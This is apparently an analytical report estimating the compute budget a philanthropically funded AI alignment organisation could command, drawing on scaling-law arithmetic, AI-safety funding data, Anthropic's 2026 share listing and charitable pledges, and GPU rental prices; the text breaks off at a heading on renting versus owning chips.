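# How much computing power a non-governmental AI alignment effort could command, compared with large companies and national programmes

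## The question and the quantities it depends on

AI alignment is the field of research that tries to make advanced AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend. Large AI companies do some of this research, and charities, university groups and other non-profit bodies do some on much smaller budgets. The difference in budgets matters because AI development requires computing power, which is expensive. The computing power used to develop or run AI is called compute, and it can be counted in arithmetic operations, chips or dollars. For example, an amount of compute could be given as ten thousand chips running for three months, or as a $50 million bill for rented chips.

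If capability follows compute, a safety-minded group with a thousandth of a large company's compute may be unable to build the most capable systems, and perhaps unable even to study them. The evidence that capability does follow compute is fairly good. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, list data, algorithms and compute as the technical inputs to AI, with skilled people to combine them. They rely on scaling laws, which are curves fitted to many training experiments: a model's average error falls smoothly, roughly as a power law, as its developers add compute, data and size. (The curves are much worse at predicting when a model will manage some particular task.)

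According to the same paper, the compute used for notable AI systems doubled about every six months and grew 350 million-fold in 13 years. The computing speed that a dollar buys doubled only every two to two and a half years, so it grew less than a hundredfold over 13 years. Larger budgets account for most of the rest, which makes keeping up a problem of money in particular. If cheaper chips had driven the whole increase, a small group could have kept up by waiting. Instead, the first groups to reproduce GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, either had a great deal of compute or had large grants from organisations that did.

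Whether alignment researchers need this much compute is more contested. The best-known case that they do is *Core views on AI safety* (2023), by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. Anthropic argued that some of the most serious problems might appear only in systems near human level, and that certain safety methods work only on large models, among them debate, in which AI systems argue opposite sides before a judge. *Does progress in AI safety require progress in AI* calls this view the capability-enabled safety hypothesis. *The Checklist*, an account from inside Anthropic of what success at AI safety would involve, also ties the company's safety work to frontier technology and to finding enough compute. These views warrant some caution because they come from people at a company whose business is training large models. Anthropic conceded that smaller models could conceivably be enough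 for safety research, but did not believe that they were. Researchers can also study a large model without training it, if somebody else has trained it and gives them sufficient access.

### What counts as an alignment effort

In this report, an alignment effort is a non-governmental body whose mission is to make advanced AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend. Examples include a charity that funds alignment research, a consortium of universities that pools grants to train a model for safety experiments, and a non-profit laboratory, even one that charges for some of its services. Their backers give money without expecting a financial return. State bodies are excluded, even if they focus on safety, because they can draw on taxes.

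Anthropic is hard to classify. It might well count as an alignment effort by its stated purpose, since its 2023 essay gives the need for safety research on frontier systems as a major reason for the company's existence. But it is also a frontier lab, meaning a company that trains models at or near the highest capability of the day, and it pays for them with investors' money. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts the total it has raised at $141 billion. No charity could raise that much in donations, and the investors expect a return.

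Anthropic's legal form reflects both aims. It is a public benefit corporation, whose directors may weigh a stated public purpose beside profit. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October 2026 to list its shares, says that the company must balance stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people affected by its conduct, and its chartered purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees with no financial stake, elects some of the directors. According to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), Anthropic wanted an arrangement that would commit it to safety and still let investors make money.

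It is unclear how firmly the arrangement binds the company. According to *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, an Associated Press report published by Boston 25 News, the trust directly elects three directors and the other shareholders elect three, with the founders holding a majority of those shareholders' votes. The trust nominates a seventh director, but needs the consent of a committee that the founders are likely to control. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, told the Associated Press that the trustees cannot determine directors' or managers' everyday decisions.

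For an estimate of compute, though, the quality of the governance is secondary. Unlike a charity, Anthropic can raise money against future profits and must then earn them, partly by spending compute on customers. Anthropic's founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, however, and some of that money could go to charities working on alignment.

### From chips to operations

A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on numbers with a decimal point, such as multiplying 1.5 by 2.25. A nearly identical abbreviation, FLOPS, stands for a speed. The guide *FLOP, FLOPs, FLOPS, IsoFLOP* (2026) warns that people who confuse the two make mistakes of an order of magnitude. In this report, FLOP always means a count of operations, and FLOP/s means operations per second.

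A training run is the single computation that produces a model, as distinct from the experiments before it and the serving of users after it. In 2020, for example, OpenAI trained an image model, the large version of ImageGPT, in roughly 2,500 chip-days on Nvidia's V100 chip. The size of a run is its total number of FLOP, and the usual way to estimate it is a multiplication:

training compute = number of chips × running time × peak speed per chip × utilisation

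Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that the run achieves. A chip that does 400 operations in the time it could do 1,000 has a utilisation of 40%. It spends the rest of the time waiting for data from memory or from other chips. Epoch AI, a research institute that keeps a database of AI models, gives 30–50% as typical for large runs in its method notes, *Estimation*. Sevilla, Heim and colleagues had earlier recommended assuming 30% for language models. Epoch AI also assumed 30% for the ImageGPT run. A V100 has a peak of 1.25 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s and a day has 86,400 seconds, so the run took about 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP.

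Chips of different generations are usually compared in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s that would have the same peak speed. An H100 has a peak of about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, and eight V100s come to about one H100-equivalent. These peak speeds are for 16-bit arithmetic. Many newer runs use 8-bit numbers, at which an H100 is twice as fast, so a comparison that ignores the number format can be off by a factor of two.

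Now take 10,000 H100s and let them work on one model for 100 days, which is 8.64 million seconds, at 40% utilisation:

10,000 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s × 8.64 × 10⁶ s × 0.4 ≈ 3.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP

A second way to estimate training compute uses the model's size and the amount of training data. Epoch AI prefers this method where developers publish enough detail, because it doesn't require a guess about utilisation. For a language model in which every parameter takes part in every step, training compute is about 6 × parameters × tokens. Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the word fragments it learns from. By this rule, 3.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP is enough to train a model of 400 billion parameters on about 14 trillion tokens.

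GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, is a familiar reference point at this scale. Berg and Ho (2025), in *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, give Epoch AI's estimate of its training compute as 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which the 10,000 H100s would take about 61 days to perform. GPT-4 is no guide to the present frontier, because by mid-2025 the largest training run that Berg and Ho knew of, for xAI's Grok 3, was already about twenty times larger. OpenAI never published the figure for GPT-4, and Epoch AI, working from second-hand reports, gives its estimate the least certain of its three grades, meaning the true value may be about 31 times higher or lower.

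### One run, one year, one stock of chips

Suppose an organisation owns those 10,000 H100s. Its stock is 10,000 H100-equivalents, whether the chips are busy or idle. If they run all year at 40% utilisation, they perform about 1.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. A single 100-day training run uses 3.5 × 10²⁵ of that, a little over a quarter. All three numbers correctly describe how much compute the organisation has, and much confusion in public comparisons comes from setting one organisation's stock or yearly total against another's largest run.

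At the other end of the scale, Berg and Ho project that the AI chips in the United States could add up to around 27 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2027. They estimate that if all these chips worked on one model for 100 days, the run would use about 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP. The multiplication above gives about 9 × 10²⁸ for the same chips, or close to 2 × 10²⁹ with 8-bit numbers. Differences of this size between reasonable calculations are normal in this field, so nobody should make much of the difference between a compute gap (the ratio of a richer developer's compute to an alignment effort's) of two and one of three.

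A company's largest training run uses a modest part of its computing power for the year, because the same chips are also used for other work. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* reports that Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, including $2.38 billion to serve paying customers. It estimates that at least $5.93 billion went to training, research and the company's internal use of Claude.

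Final training runs are the smaller part even of research compute. Experiment compute is the compute a developer spends on research and trial runs, for instance on training twenty small models to find out which of twenty recipes deserves a large run. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that most compute spending at AI labs goes to experiments. This is true even of MiniMax and Zhipu AI, two Chinese companies that can borrow ideas from richer rivals and that together spent less than a tenth as much on compute in 2025 as Anthropic did. An alignment effort that budgets only for one large run therefore leaves out what is normally the larger expense, unless it can take a tested recipe from someone else.

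### The four factors

Compute measured in FLOP leaves out the quality of the methods. Algorithmic efficiency is how little compute a developer needs to reach a given level of capability: if a new training method reaches last year's level with a third of the compute, efficiency has risen threefold. Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency relative to a base year, so 10²⁵ FLOP with methods three times as efficient as the base year's count as 3 × 10²⁵. With these terms the whole estimate fits on one line:

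effective compute = money raised × share spent on compute × FLOP per dollar × algorithmic efficiency

Suppose a charity raises $100 million and spends half of it on compute, at 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar (a round number for illustration). If it uses base-year methods, the last factor is 1, and the result is 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about the compute used to train GPT-4. If the $100 million is yearly income, this is the total for a year, and the largest single training run is smaller.

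Because the formula is a product, the ratio between two developers' effective compute is the product of their ratios in each factor. Suppose a company has 200 times as much money as a charity and spends 80% of it on compute, while the charity spends 50%. If both pay the same price and use the same methods, the company has 320 times the effective compute. If the charity finds methods twice as efficient and keeps them secret, the ratio falls to 160. If it publishes them, the company adopts them too and the ratio returns to 320. Epoch AI makes the same point about Chinese and American developers, for whom a tenfold gap stays the same size if a new technique helps both equally.

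Money raised should include gifts in kind, such as donated time on a company's chips, valued at what the charity would otherwise have paid. The share spent on compute is limited because some money must pay the people who run the experiments. Berg and Ho allow 80% for hardware in a national project, and a research charity with a large staff would be well below that. FLOP per dollar already accounts for utilisation, and it depends on whether the developer rents or buys chips. A renter pays by the hour, while a buyer gets more FLOP per dollar the longer the chips run. Chips also take time to obtain. Sastry and colleagues noted in 2024 that even companies with budgets in the billions waited months or years for large orders.

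Algorithmic efficiency is the least precise of the four quantities, because no single multiplier holds for every task and scale. Epoch AI points out that some advances, including the Transformer design behind today's language models, save proportionally more compute in larger runs. Two developers with identical methods may therefore differ in efficiency because one trains bigger models, in which case simply multiplying the quantities together understates the gap between them.

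## How much money an alignment effort could raise

Donors have paid for AI safety work for about a decade, mostly in small amounts. AI safety includes alignment, but also policy work, defences against misuse and courses for new researchers. The Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity that encourages people to give where their money does the most good, estimated that the whole field spent about $9 million in 2017. 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice charity, estimated that the effective altruism movement spent about $40 million on AI safety in 2019. *AI safety philanthropic capital* (PierreChuzeville, 2026), a scenario model published on a forum, uses a baseline of $220 million for 2025. The 2017 and 2025 figures imply growth of nearly 50% a year, but this rate is rough because each estimate defines the field differently.

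### What funders give now

| Funder | Year | Amount | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 2025 | about $1 billion | All causes, including global health and farm animal welfare |
| Coefficient Giving, technical AI safety team | 2025 | over $140 million | Technical safety research (about $40 million in 2024) |
| Longview Philanthropy | 2025 | over $60 million | Gifts it directed, mostly other donors' money |
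| Longview Philanthropy | first half of 2026 | about $177 million | Rise in its published running total for AI risk |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 2025 | $34 million | All causes; about $29 million went to AI |
| Macroscopic | 2026, planned | up to $100 million | AI safety and some other causes |
| Schmidt Sciences | 2025 | $10 million | A programme on the science of AI safety |
| OpenAI Foundation | 2026, planned | $1 billion | All causes, including life sciences |

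Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is by far the largest of these funders in AI safety. It mainly spends the fortune of Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna. Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours estimated in early 2025 that more than half of philanthropic money for AI safety came from the couple's foundation, Good Ventures. Coefficient's AI fund, which covers more than technical research, lists 184 grants for 2025.

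Several of these funders give through one another, so adding up the whole table would count some money twice. The 2025 figures for Coefficient's technical team, Longview and the AI part of the Survival and Flourishing Fund come to about $230 million, close to PierreChuzeville's baseline. The total for 2026 will be much higher. Coefficient is on course to more than double its AI safety giving, and the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI, had announced about $130 million in grants by the middle of the year.

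A single organisation normally gets a small share of this, but some get far more. By the start of 2025, Coefficient's median AI safety grant was about $257,000 and its average $1.67 million; the median at the Survival and Flourishing Fund was $100,000. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reports that Redwood Research, a non-profit laboratory, runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient. In an exceptional case, Vitalik Buterin, a co-creator of the Ethereum network, gave the Future of Life Institute cryptocurrency worth $665 million in 2021. The size of that gift was unplanned and came from a sudden rise in the price of an asset he happened to hold. The next wave of money, if it comes, will have a similar origin.

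### The shares that could become donations

Anthropic sold 980 million shares at $83 each in November 2026. According to *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026), the sale raised a record $81.3 billion and valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, counting shares that employees and others have a right to receive later. The shares opened at $111.50 and closed the first day at $97.17, according to ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). By 23 November they stood at $87.64. The amounts below use the $83 offer price unless otherwise stated.

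Anthropic's seven co-founders own the largest block of shares with a charitable pledge attached. Reuters' estimates, carried by the Indian business newspaper Mint, put the holdings of Dario Amodei, the chief executive, at $20.07 billion and those of each of the others at close to $20 billion. They have pledged 80% of the total of about $140 billion, or $112 billion. So far they have turned very little of their stock into cash. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed two days before trading began, lists 23.6 million shares for sale by existing stockholders, and Astera's *Сооснователи Anthropic планируют продать часть акций при выходе на биржу*, a Russian trade report, attributes about 3.3 million of them to each co-founder. That is roughly $280 million apiece, or between 1% and 2% of each holding.

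Employees have also pledged shares to charity. About half of the staff take part in a programme under which Anthropic adds three shares for each share given by a longer-serving employee and one for each share given by a newer employee. Canelakes cites an estimate by the news site TechCrunch that employees have pledged about $23 billion, which would draw about $53 billion in matching shares. TechCrunch assumed $95 a share. At the offer price, the pledges and matching shares would together be worth about $66 billion. Many of these gifts go through donor-advised funds, which are charitable accounts holding assets that donors have already given away. Donors can still advise on when and where the money is granted.

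Anthropic itself has put 846.8 million shares, worth about $70 billion, into its Public Benefit Fund. These were 5% of the company's fully diluted shares at the end of June, but are now closer to 4.7% because Anthropic has since issued new shares. The Straits Times' *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new ‘public benefit fund’* reports that the board may add another 2% of the company for every 50% rise in its value above a baseline. The fund is a limited liability company that Anthropic wholly owns, so Anthropic decides what the fund pays for.

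The co-founders' pledges, the employee programme and the fund come to about $248 billion, or a sixth of Anthropic's value. The Straits Times puts the total at roughly 20% of the company's shares, so TechCrunch's estimate of the employees' part may be too low.

The OpenAI Foundation holds a larger stake than any of these. It is worth about $221.5 billion at the $852 billion valuation investors gave OpenAI in March 2026, but its value is often misreported. Olson (2026), in *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*, puts it at 26% of OpenAI, "worth about $130 billion based on the company's current valuation", which would make the whole company worth only $500 billion. The $130 billion figure seems to be left over from the previous year. Taylor (2025), in *Statement on OpenAI's Nonprofit and PBC*, wrote on the company's behalf in September 2025 that the stake would exceed $100 billion.

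Dilution can't explain the difference. When a company issues new shares, existing holders own a smaller percentage of it, and the foundation's stake would have to have shrunk to about 15% to be worth $130 billion today. A later estimate has it at 25.8%. Besides, selling new shares at a fair price lowers a holder's percentage without lowering the value of the holding. If a company worth $500 billion sells $100 billion of new shares, a holder of 26% ends up with 21.7% of a company worth $600 billion, which is still $130 billion. (Shares that a company gives to its staff as pay are different, and do cost the other holders something.)

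| Source of money | Value | Who decides on grants | When large sales can begin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Co-founders' pledges | $112 billion | The seven co-founders | Partly from about May 2027, fully by November 2027 |
| Employees' pledges and company match | $66 billion | Individual employees | Mostly spring 2027 |
| Public Benefit Fund | $70 billion | Anthropic | No timetable announced |
| OpenAI Foundation | about $220 billion | The foundation's board | OpenAI had not listed when Anthropic did |

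The total is about $470 billion, roughly 2,000 times what the AI safety field received in 2025. At most a small part of it will ever go to alignment.

### What forecasters expect

Alexander Berger, the chief executive of Coefficient Giving, expects new AI wealth to add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy, which he compared to four or five more Gates Foundations. Stan reports that he made the estimate in September 2026, before Anthropic's listing, and that it depends on both Anthropic and OpenAI going public. The estimate covers donations to every cause, from universities to malaria nets, and comes from an internal Coefficient model that outsiders have not checked.

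Nan Ransohoff's estimate, in an article that PierreChuzeville summarises, has a similar scope. She puts gross assets at about $370 billion and possible spending at $37–100 billion a year, or 10–27% of the assets. That is fast for philanthropy. American private foundations must pay out about 5% a year, and many pay little more. A donor who expects powerful AI within a few years might well spend faster, and Moskovitz and Tuna have long said they want to give their fortune away within their lifetimes, but most large donors have given more slowly than they first intended.

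PierreChuzeville starts from similar wealth and estimates how much of it would reach AI safety, strictly defined. The model begins with $310.7 billion: $221.5 billion at the OpenAI Foundation, $78.3 billion from Anthropic's co-founders and $10.9 billion from Anthropic's employees. It then adjusts for how long shares take to sell, how fast donors give and which causes they choose. In the base case, new money for AI safety rises from $0.41 billion in 2027 to $6.84 billion in 2028, then stays roughly level until 2035. The jump comes from assuming that OpenAI's and Anthropic's shares both become easy to sell in the same year.

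The model's inputs and outputs imply that about 4.7% of the co-founders' pool reaches AI safety each year, against 1.4% of the OpenAI Foundation's, so the smaller pool supplies more than half of the money ($3.68 billion against $3.17 billion). At the offer price, the co-founders' pledges are worth $112 billion instead of $78.3 billion, and the same rate would yield about $5.3 billion a year from them. But that rate is a guess about what seven people intend to do, and PierreChuzeville describes the work as a scenario model, not a forecast.

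The model also limits how much the field could spend well. In 2028 this limit is $0.92 billion, about four times the 2025 baseline, and the remaining $5.9 billion would have to be saved for later. The unspent money grows to about $20 billion by 2032, and the field is first able to use a full year's money in 2033.

### From pledged shares to one organisation's budget

None of these projections gets as far as a single alignment effort. For that, the estimate needs more steps:

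yearly income = gross assets × share that can be sold × yearly payout × share for AI safety × share for technical alignment × share for one organisation

The following cases are for 2028, the first full year in which Anthropic's co-founders can sell freely.

Gross assets come to about $90 billion in the low case, about $400 billion in the middle case and about $700 billion in the high case. In the low case, Anthropic's shares fall to half the offer price and only the co-founders' and employees' gifts count. The middle case uses the offer price and adds the OpenAI Foundation, but leaves out the Public Benefit Fund for reasons given below. In the high case, all four pools count and prices rise by half.

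The low and middle cases assume that donors can sell half of their holdings by 2028, and the high case assumes 80%. Owners of shares in a newly listed company usually agree not to sell for a while, and at Anthropic these lock-ups end in stages. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic Stock Lock-Up Expiry*, up to 1.6 billion shares could become available in the first 76 days, and up to 3 billion more on a single later date, either after the results for the first quarter of 2027 or 180 days after the prospectus, whichever is sooner. The co-founders wait longest, up to 365 days. The lock-ups will therefore all have ended by 2028, but the size of the market might still limit sales. Three billion shares are worth about $250 billion at the offer price, three times what the record listing raised, and a donor who sells a very large block quickly gets a worse price. OpenAI's shares are even harder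 to sell while the company remains private.

Keeping voting control, a common reason for founders to hold on to shares, is a weaker reason here. The co-founders' majority of the stockholders' votes comes from a special class of share with no economic value, so they can give away ordinary shares without losing that majority.

The cases assume annual payouts of 5%, 10% and 15% of the sellable amount. Five per cent is the legal minimum for private foundations, but donor-advised funds have no minimum.

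**AI safety.** The middle case is about 12%, the share of its first $2.8 billion that Coefficient spent on AI safety. The low and high cases are 5% and 25%. The Survival and Flourishing Fund spent about 85% in 2025, but it exists largely to fund AI safety, so it is a poor guide to new donors with many other interests.

**Technical alignment.** Coefficient's technical grants in 2025 were over 60% of PierreChuzeville's total for the field. Some of this money paid for other technical work, such as tests for dangerous abilities, so the cases use 30%, 40% and 50%.

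Redwood's $36 million would be about a quarter of Coefficient's technical grants for 2025 if it all covered one year, and less if it covered several. The cases use 10%, 20% and 30% for one organisation's share.

| Step | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gross assets | $90 billion | $400 billion | $700 billion |
| Can be sold by 2028 | 50%: $45 billion | 50%: $200 billion | 80%: $560 billion |
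| Paid out in a year | 5%: $2.3 billion | 10%: $20 billion | 15%: $84 billion |
| To AI safety | 5%: $110 million | 12%: $2.4 billion | 25%: $21 billion |
| To technical alignment | 30%: $34 million | 40%: $960 million | 50%: $10.5 billion |
| To one organisation | 10%: $3 million | 20%: $190 million | 30%: $3.2 billion |

These figures count only new money. Today's funders can already give a strong organisation a few tens of millions of dollars, so reasonable round numbers for its total yearly income are $30 million in the low case, $200 million in the middle case and $3 billion in the high case. In the low case, the new wealth hardly matters. In the high case, the organisation's yearly income would be several times what all the AI safety funders in the first table gave in 2025, but less than Anthropic spent on compute in the first half of 2026.

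The high case is about a thousand times the low case. That range is too wide, because the low case requires every step to go badly and the high case requires every step to go well. If the steps vary independently, some will turn out better than the middle case and some worse. Combining the deviations on that assumption (as the root of the sum of squares, on a logarithmic scale) gives a range of about $25 million to $650 million. The steps aren't fully independent, since a boom in AI shares would make the assets both larger and easier to sell, so the true range is wider than this but narrower than a thousandfold.

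The middle case for AI safety as a whole, $2.4 billion, is about a third of PierreChuzeville's $6.84 billion. Most of the difference comes from different guesses about what the donors will fund. There is very little evidence on this, and doubling the AI safety share in the middle case doubles the organisation's income.

### Will the donors pay?

The co-founders' pledges are not legally binding. Anthropic's prospectus describes them as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, and the co-founders have not settled the timing, the amounts or the recipients. Removing the pledges from the middle case lowers the organisation's income from about $190 million to about $140 million. This probably understates the loss, because the middle case uses the same percentage for every pool, although the co-founders are likely to care more about AI safety than the OpenAI Foundation does. In PierreChuzeville's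 base case, the co-founders supply 54% of the money.

The pledges are more credible because all seven co-founders made the same promise in public, and breaking it would embarrass people whose company promotes itself as responsible. The employees' gifts are more secure than the pledges, since a donor cannot take back shares once they are in a donor-advised fund. But the donor can delay grants from the fund, and the law sets no deadline, so money that already belongs to charity may sit in an account for many years while alignment researchers look for funding.

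A more serious problem for an outside alignment effort is that Anthropic does not seem to intend its Public Benefit Fund for this purpose. Olson reports that much of the company's public-benefit work, including research on safety and on interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), will stay inside the company. The fund is meant for other kinds of giving, and the examples so far are donations to non-profits, payments to particular groups of people and help for workers whom AI displaces. The middle case therefore leaves the fund out. Anthropic could reasonably reply that money for safety research does as much good inside the company as outside. Its researchers can use the newest models without applying for access. But they also work for a business with a product to sell, and an outside group could check their conclusions.

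The company's recent gifts fit the same pattern. Canelakes lists $50 million committed to a donor-advised fund for non-profits in the San Francisco area, $200 million for work on AI and the labour market, and $150 million for a fellowship that places people at non-profits to help them use AI. The first $500,000 from the donor-advised fund went to a food bank, a winter shelter and two other local causes. Anthropic has separately given $40 million to Public First Action, which campaigns for AI safeguards. None of these gifts is for alignment research. Canelakes was writing on 23 November, four days after trading began, when most of the people who might give to alignment could not yet sell or donate most of their shares. The absence of these people from the list is therefore weak evidence about what they will do in 2027 and 2028.

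### Money that depends on AI share prices

Nearly all of the new money is in the shares of AI companies, so its value depends on how investors feel about AI. Canelakes gives the example of the employee programme and the Public Benefit Fund, which TechCrunch valued at $156 billion on the first day of trading. Two trading days later the same shares were worth about $144 billion, and at the offer price they would be worth $136 billion. These are small movements for a technology stock. If the AI boom ended badly, the pool could lose most of its value.

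AI safety has already lost a major funder once. The FTX Future Fund, which gave away a cryptocurrency fortune, granted about $32 million to AI safety projects between February and August 2022. In November its parent company went bankrupt, and some recipients had to return their grants. People had left jobs to start organisations because they expected that money, so more applicants were left competing for the funds that had existed before. Anthropic is a very different company, with real customers and audited accounts, but an alignment effort would still be taking a large risk if it signed a five-year contract for chips while relying on promised shares to pay for it.

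Another difficulty, according to Stan, is that independent scrutiny of AI companies is coming to depend on those companies' valuations. An organisation whose income falls when Anthropic's share price falls may be slower to publish a finding that would lower the price. Even if nobody suppresses a finding, a grantee might choose a less awkward research question.

Donors, or the charities they give shares to, can avoid part of the financial risk by selling early, although lock-ups prevent this until 2027. One argument for keeping some of the shares is that AI companies will probably be worth more if AI progresses faster than expected, which is also when alignment money is most needed. This argument works better for a long-lived foundation than for a laboratory that has to meet a payroll every month.

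A stock market crash that halved donations to an alignment effort would also make it harder for AI companies to raise capital, and they too buy chips with investors' money. The ratio between the two budgets would therefore change less than either budget.

### Why donors might refuse this particular project

A large amount of compute for alignment work is an unusual thing to ask donors to fund. Many people who give to AI safety think that competition between developers is itself a danger, and an organisation that trains very large models could add to that competition even with good intentions. Anthropic's co-founders have another reason to hesitate, because most of their wealth is in Anthropic and they would be funding a possible competitor. They may also feel, with some justification, that they are already running such a project.

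Other critics in the field have the opposite worry. They expect the coming donations of Anthropic money to go overwhelmingly to the kind of technical research Anthropic favours, at the expense of political campaigns to slow AI down. If they are right, technical alignment could receive more than the 40% in the middle case. Both worries could be correct if a lot of money goes to small technical projects near the companies and none goes to an independent organisation with its own large computers.

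A compute-heavy project can best answer the concern that it would add to the race by being clear about what it will not do. A non-profit body that trains models to study them, sells nothing and stays well behind the frontier adds little to the race. Anthropic argued in 2023 that some safety research needs large models, which also helps the case because the company can hardly claim that outsiders have no use for them. Still, much depends on a few people's judgement. Good Ventures has stopped funding entire categories of work before, including research on the possible sentience of digital minds, and when one funder supplies half of a field's money, a single refusal can end a project. More donors with different views would reduce this risk, and the employees' gifts might help because thousands of people will each decide separately.

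### Whether the field can use the money

A shortage of people to assess applications could also limit funding. Julian Hazell, who works at Coefficient, has estimated that 30 to 60 people in the world do serious evaluation of AI safety grants. In late 2025, Coefficient had three grant investigators for technical safety, who together handled over $140 million a year, and Longview had six people making AI grants. In the middle case, technical alignment gets $960 million of new money in a year, more than a staff of this size could assess working at the same rate. Applying PierreChuzeville's limit of $0.92 billion for all AI safety in 2028 to the middle case would cut the single organisation's share to about $74 million.

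There is reason to think this limit will rise. When Coefficient's technical team tripled, its yearly grants rose from $40 million to over $140 million, and by its own assessment the good done per dollar stayed about the same. Good projects were available, but Coefficient had had too few people to find them. However, hiring is slow, and Coefficient has had trouble filling senior posts.

Compute is also one of the few things on which a research field can spend a lot of money without many people. Spending a $200 million grant on salaries would require several hundred researchers, at $400,000 each per year with overheads, and there may not be enough good ones. Spending it on rented chips would take one contract and a team that knows how to use them. A shortage of people therefore makes large donors more likely to consider projects with large computing bills, since small grants to individuals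 cannot use up this much money. For the same reason, an organisation could spend a larger share of its budget on compute in the high case than in the low one, where most of a $30 million budget would go to staff.

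## What a charity's budget buys in compute

For a charity that rents chips, the compute it gets for a dollar is what a chip does in an hour divided by the hourly price:

FLOP per dollar = peak speed × 3,600 seconds × utilisation ÷ hourly price

An H100 with a peak of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s and 40% utilisation performs 1.44 × 10¹⁸ FLOP in an hour. At $2 an hour, a dollar buys about 7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. Two dollars was a realistic price at the start of 2026, but it is now too low. The price of an H100 on a one-year contract rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, according to *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) by SemiAnalysis, a research firm that also helps AI companies find chips to rent. By 28 November the H100 price was $2.95 an hour, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026), so a dollar bought about 4.9 × 10¹⁷ FLOP.

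Nvidia's B200 and B300 chips have roughly 2.25 times the H100's peak speed at 16 bits, so they are better value for training only if they rent for less than 2.25 times as much. EconoTimes' prices for both are well above that threshold. The Business Times' *Asia data centres sound out US clients to replace China demand* gives a lower B300 price from Liquid Compute, a startup that tracks more than 200 companies that rent out chips.

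| Chip | Price per hour, late November 2026 | FLOP per dollar at 16 bits |
|---|---|---|
| H100 | $2.95 | 4.9 × 10¹⁷ |
| H200 | $6.88 | 2.1 × 10¹⁷ |
| B200 | $9.52 | 3.4 × 10¹⁷ |
| B300 (EconoTimes) | $10.85 | 3.0 × 10¹⁷ |
| B300 (Liquid Compute) | $7.19 | 4.5 × 10¹⁷ |

The H200 does arithmetic no faster than the H100 but has more memory, which matters most for serving large models to users. Its high price probably reflects demand for this use. An alignment effort that mainly trains models can therefore save money by choosing older chips, if it can find them.

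One of the two B300 prices is 50% higher than the other, though both come from the same week. S&P Global Energy, which began publishing daily chip rental prices in December 2026, says that prices vary with the provider, the type of service and the contract, so comparable compute is hard to value. Advertised prices also differ from what customers pay. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) found a median advertised price of $3.53 an hour in the same week of October.

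Compute usually gets cheaper, but in 2026 it became more expensive. In November 2025, Liquid Compute's price for a B300 was $4.55 an hour, so a dollar bought about 7.1 × 10¹⁷ FLOP on that chip, more than 1.5 times what it bought a year later. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* reports that B200 rents had risen 120% since January and H100 rents 35%. The best choice of chip seems to have changed too. In spring 2026, SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* showed the B200 at $3.68 an hour and the H100 at $2.82, which made the newer B200 much better value.

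### From dollars to training runs

At a round 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar, close to the late-2026 figure for the H100, compute budgets of different sizes buy the following:

| Compute budget | FLOP if all of it goes to one run | H100s needed for 100 days | FLOP if a fifth goes to the final run |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 5 × 10²⁴ | 1,450 | 10²⁴ |
| $100 million | 5 × 10²⁵ | 14,500 | 10²⁵ |
| $1 billion | 5 × 10²⁶ | 145,000 | 10²⁶ |
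| $10 billion | 5 × 10²⁷ | 1.45 million | 10²⁷ |

Training with 8-bit numbers could nearly double these amounts. Poor engineering could just as easily halve them, by reducing utilisation from 40% to 20%. The last two rows assume that such large orders would not change the price, which is doubtful.

The second column overstates what a charity can do, since the charity has other costs before the final run. Besides salaries, it may have to pay for data or for people to write and check training examples. The last column leaves four-fifths of the compute for experiments, which also take most of the compute at AI companies. A charity that copies a published recipe could spend a larger share on the final run, and one that mostly studies existing models might not do one.

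A fault in the software or data can also spoil a model weeks into training, and the team then has to go back to an earlier saved copy or start again. If a $20 million run fails halfway and restarts from the beginning, the finished model costs $30 million. A large company can absorb the extra $10 million, but a charity with a fixed grant would probably have to train a smaller model.

The three income cases for 2028 give a better idea of what one organisation could train. The share of money spent on compute rises from a third in the low case, where most goes to staff, to two-thirds in the high case.

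| Case | Yearly income | Compute budget | FLOP in the year | FLOP in the final run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | $30 million | $10 million | 5 × 10²⁴ | 10²⁴ |
| Middle | $200 million | $100 million | 5 × 10²⁵ | 10²⁵ |
| High | $3 billion | $2 billion | 10²⁷ | 2 × 10²⁶ |

In the middle case, the final training run would use about half as much compute as GPT-4's, at late-2026 prices. Even in the high case, it would use only about half as much as Grok 3's.

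### Renting or owning

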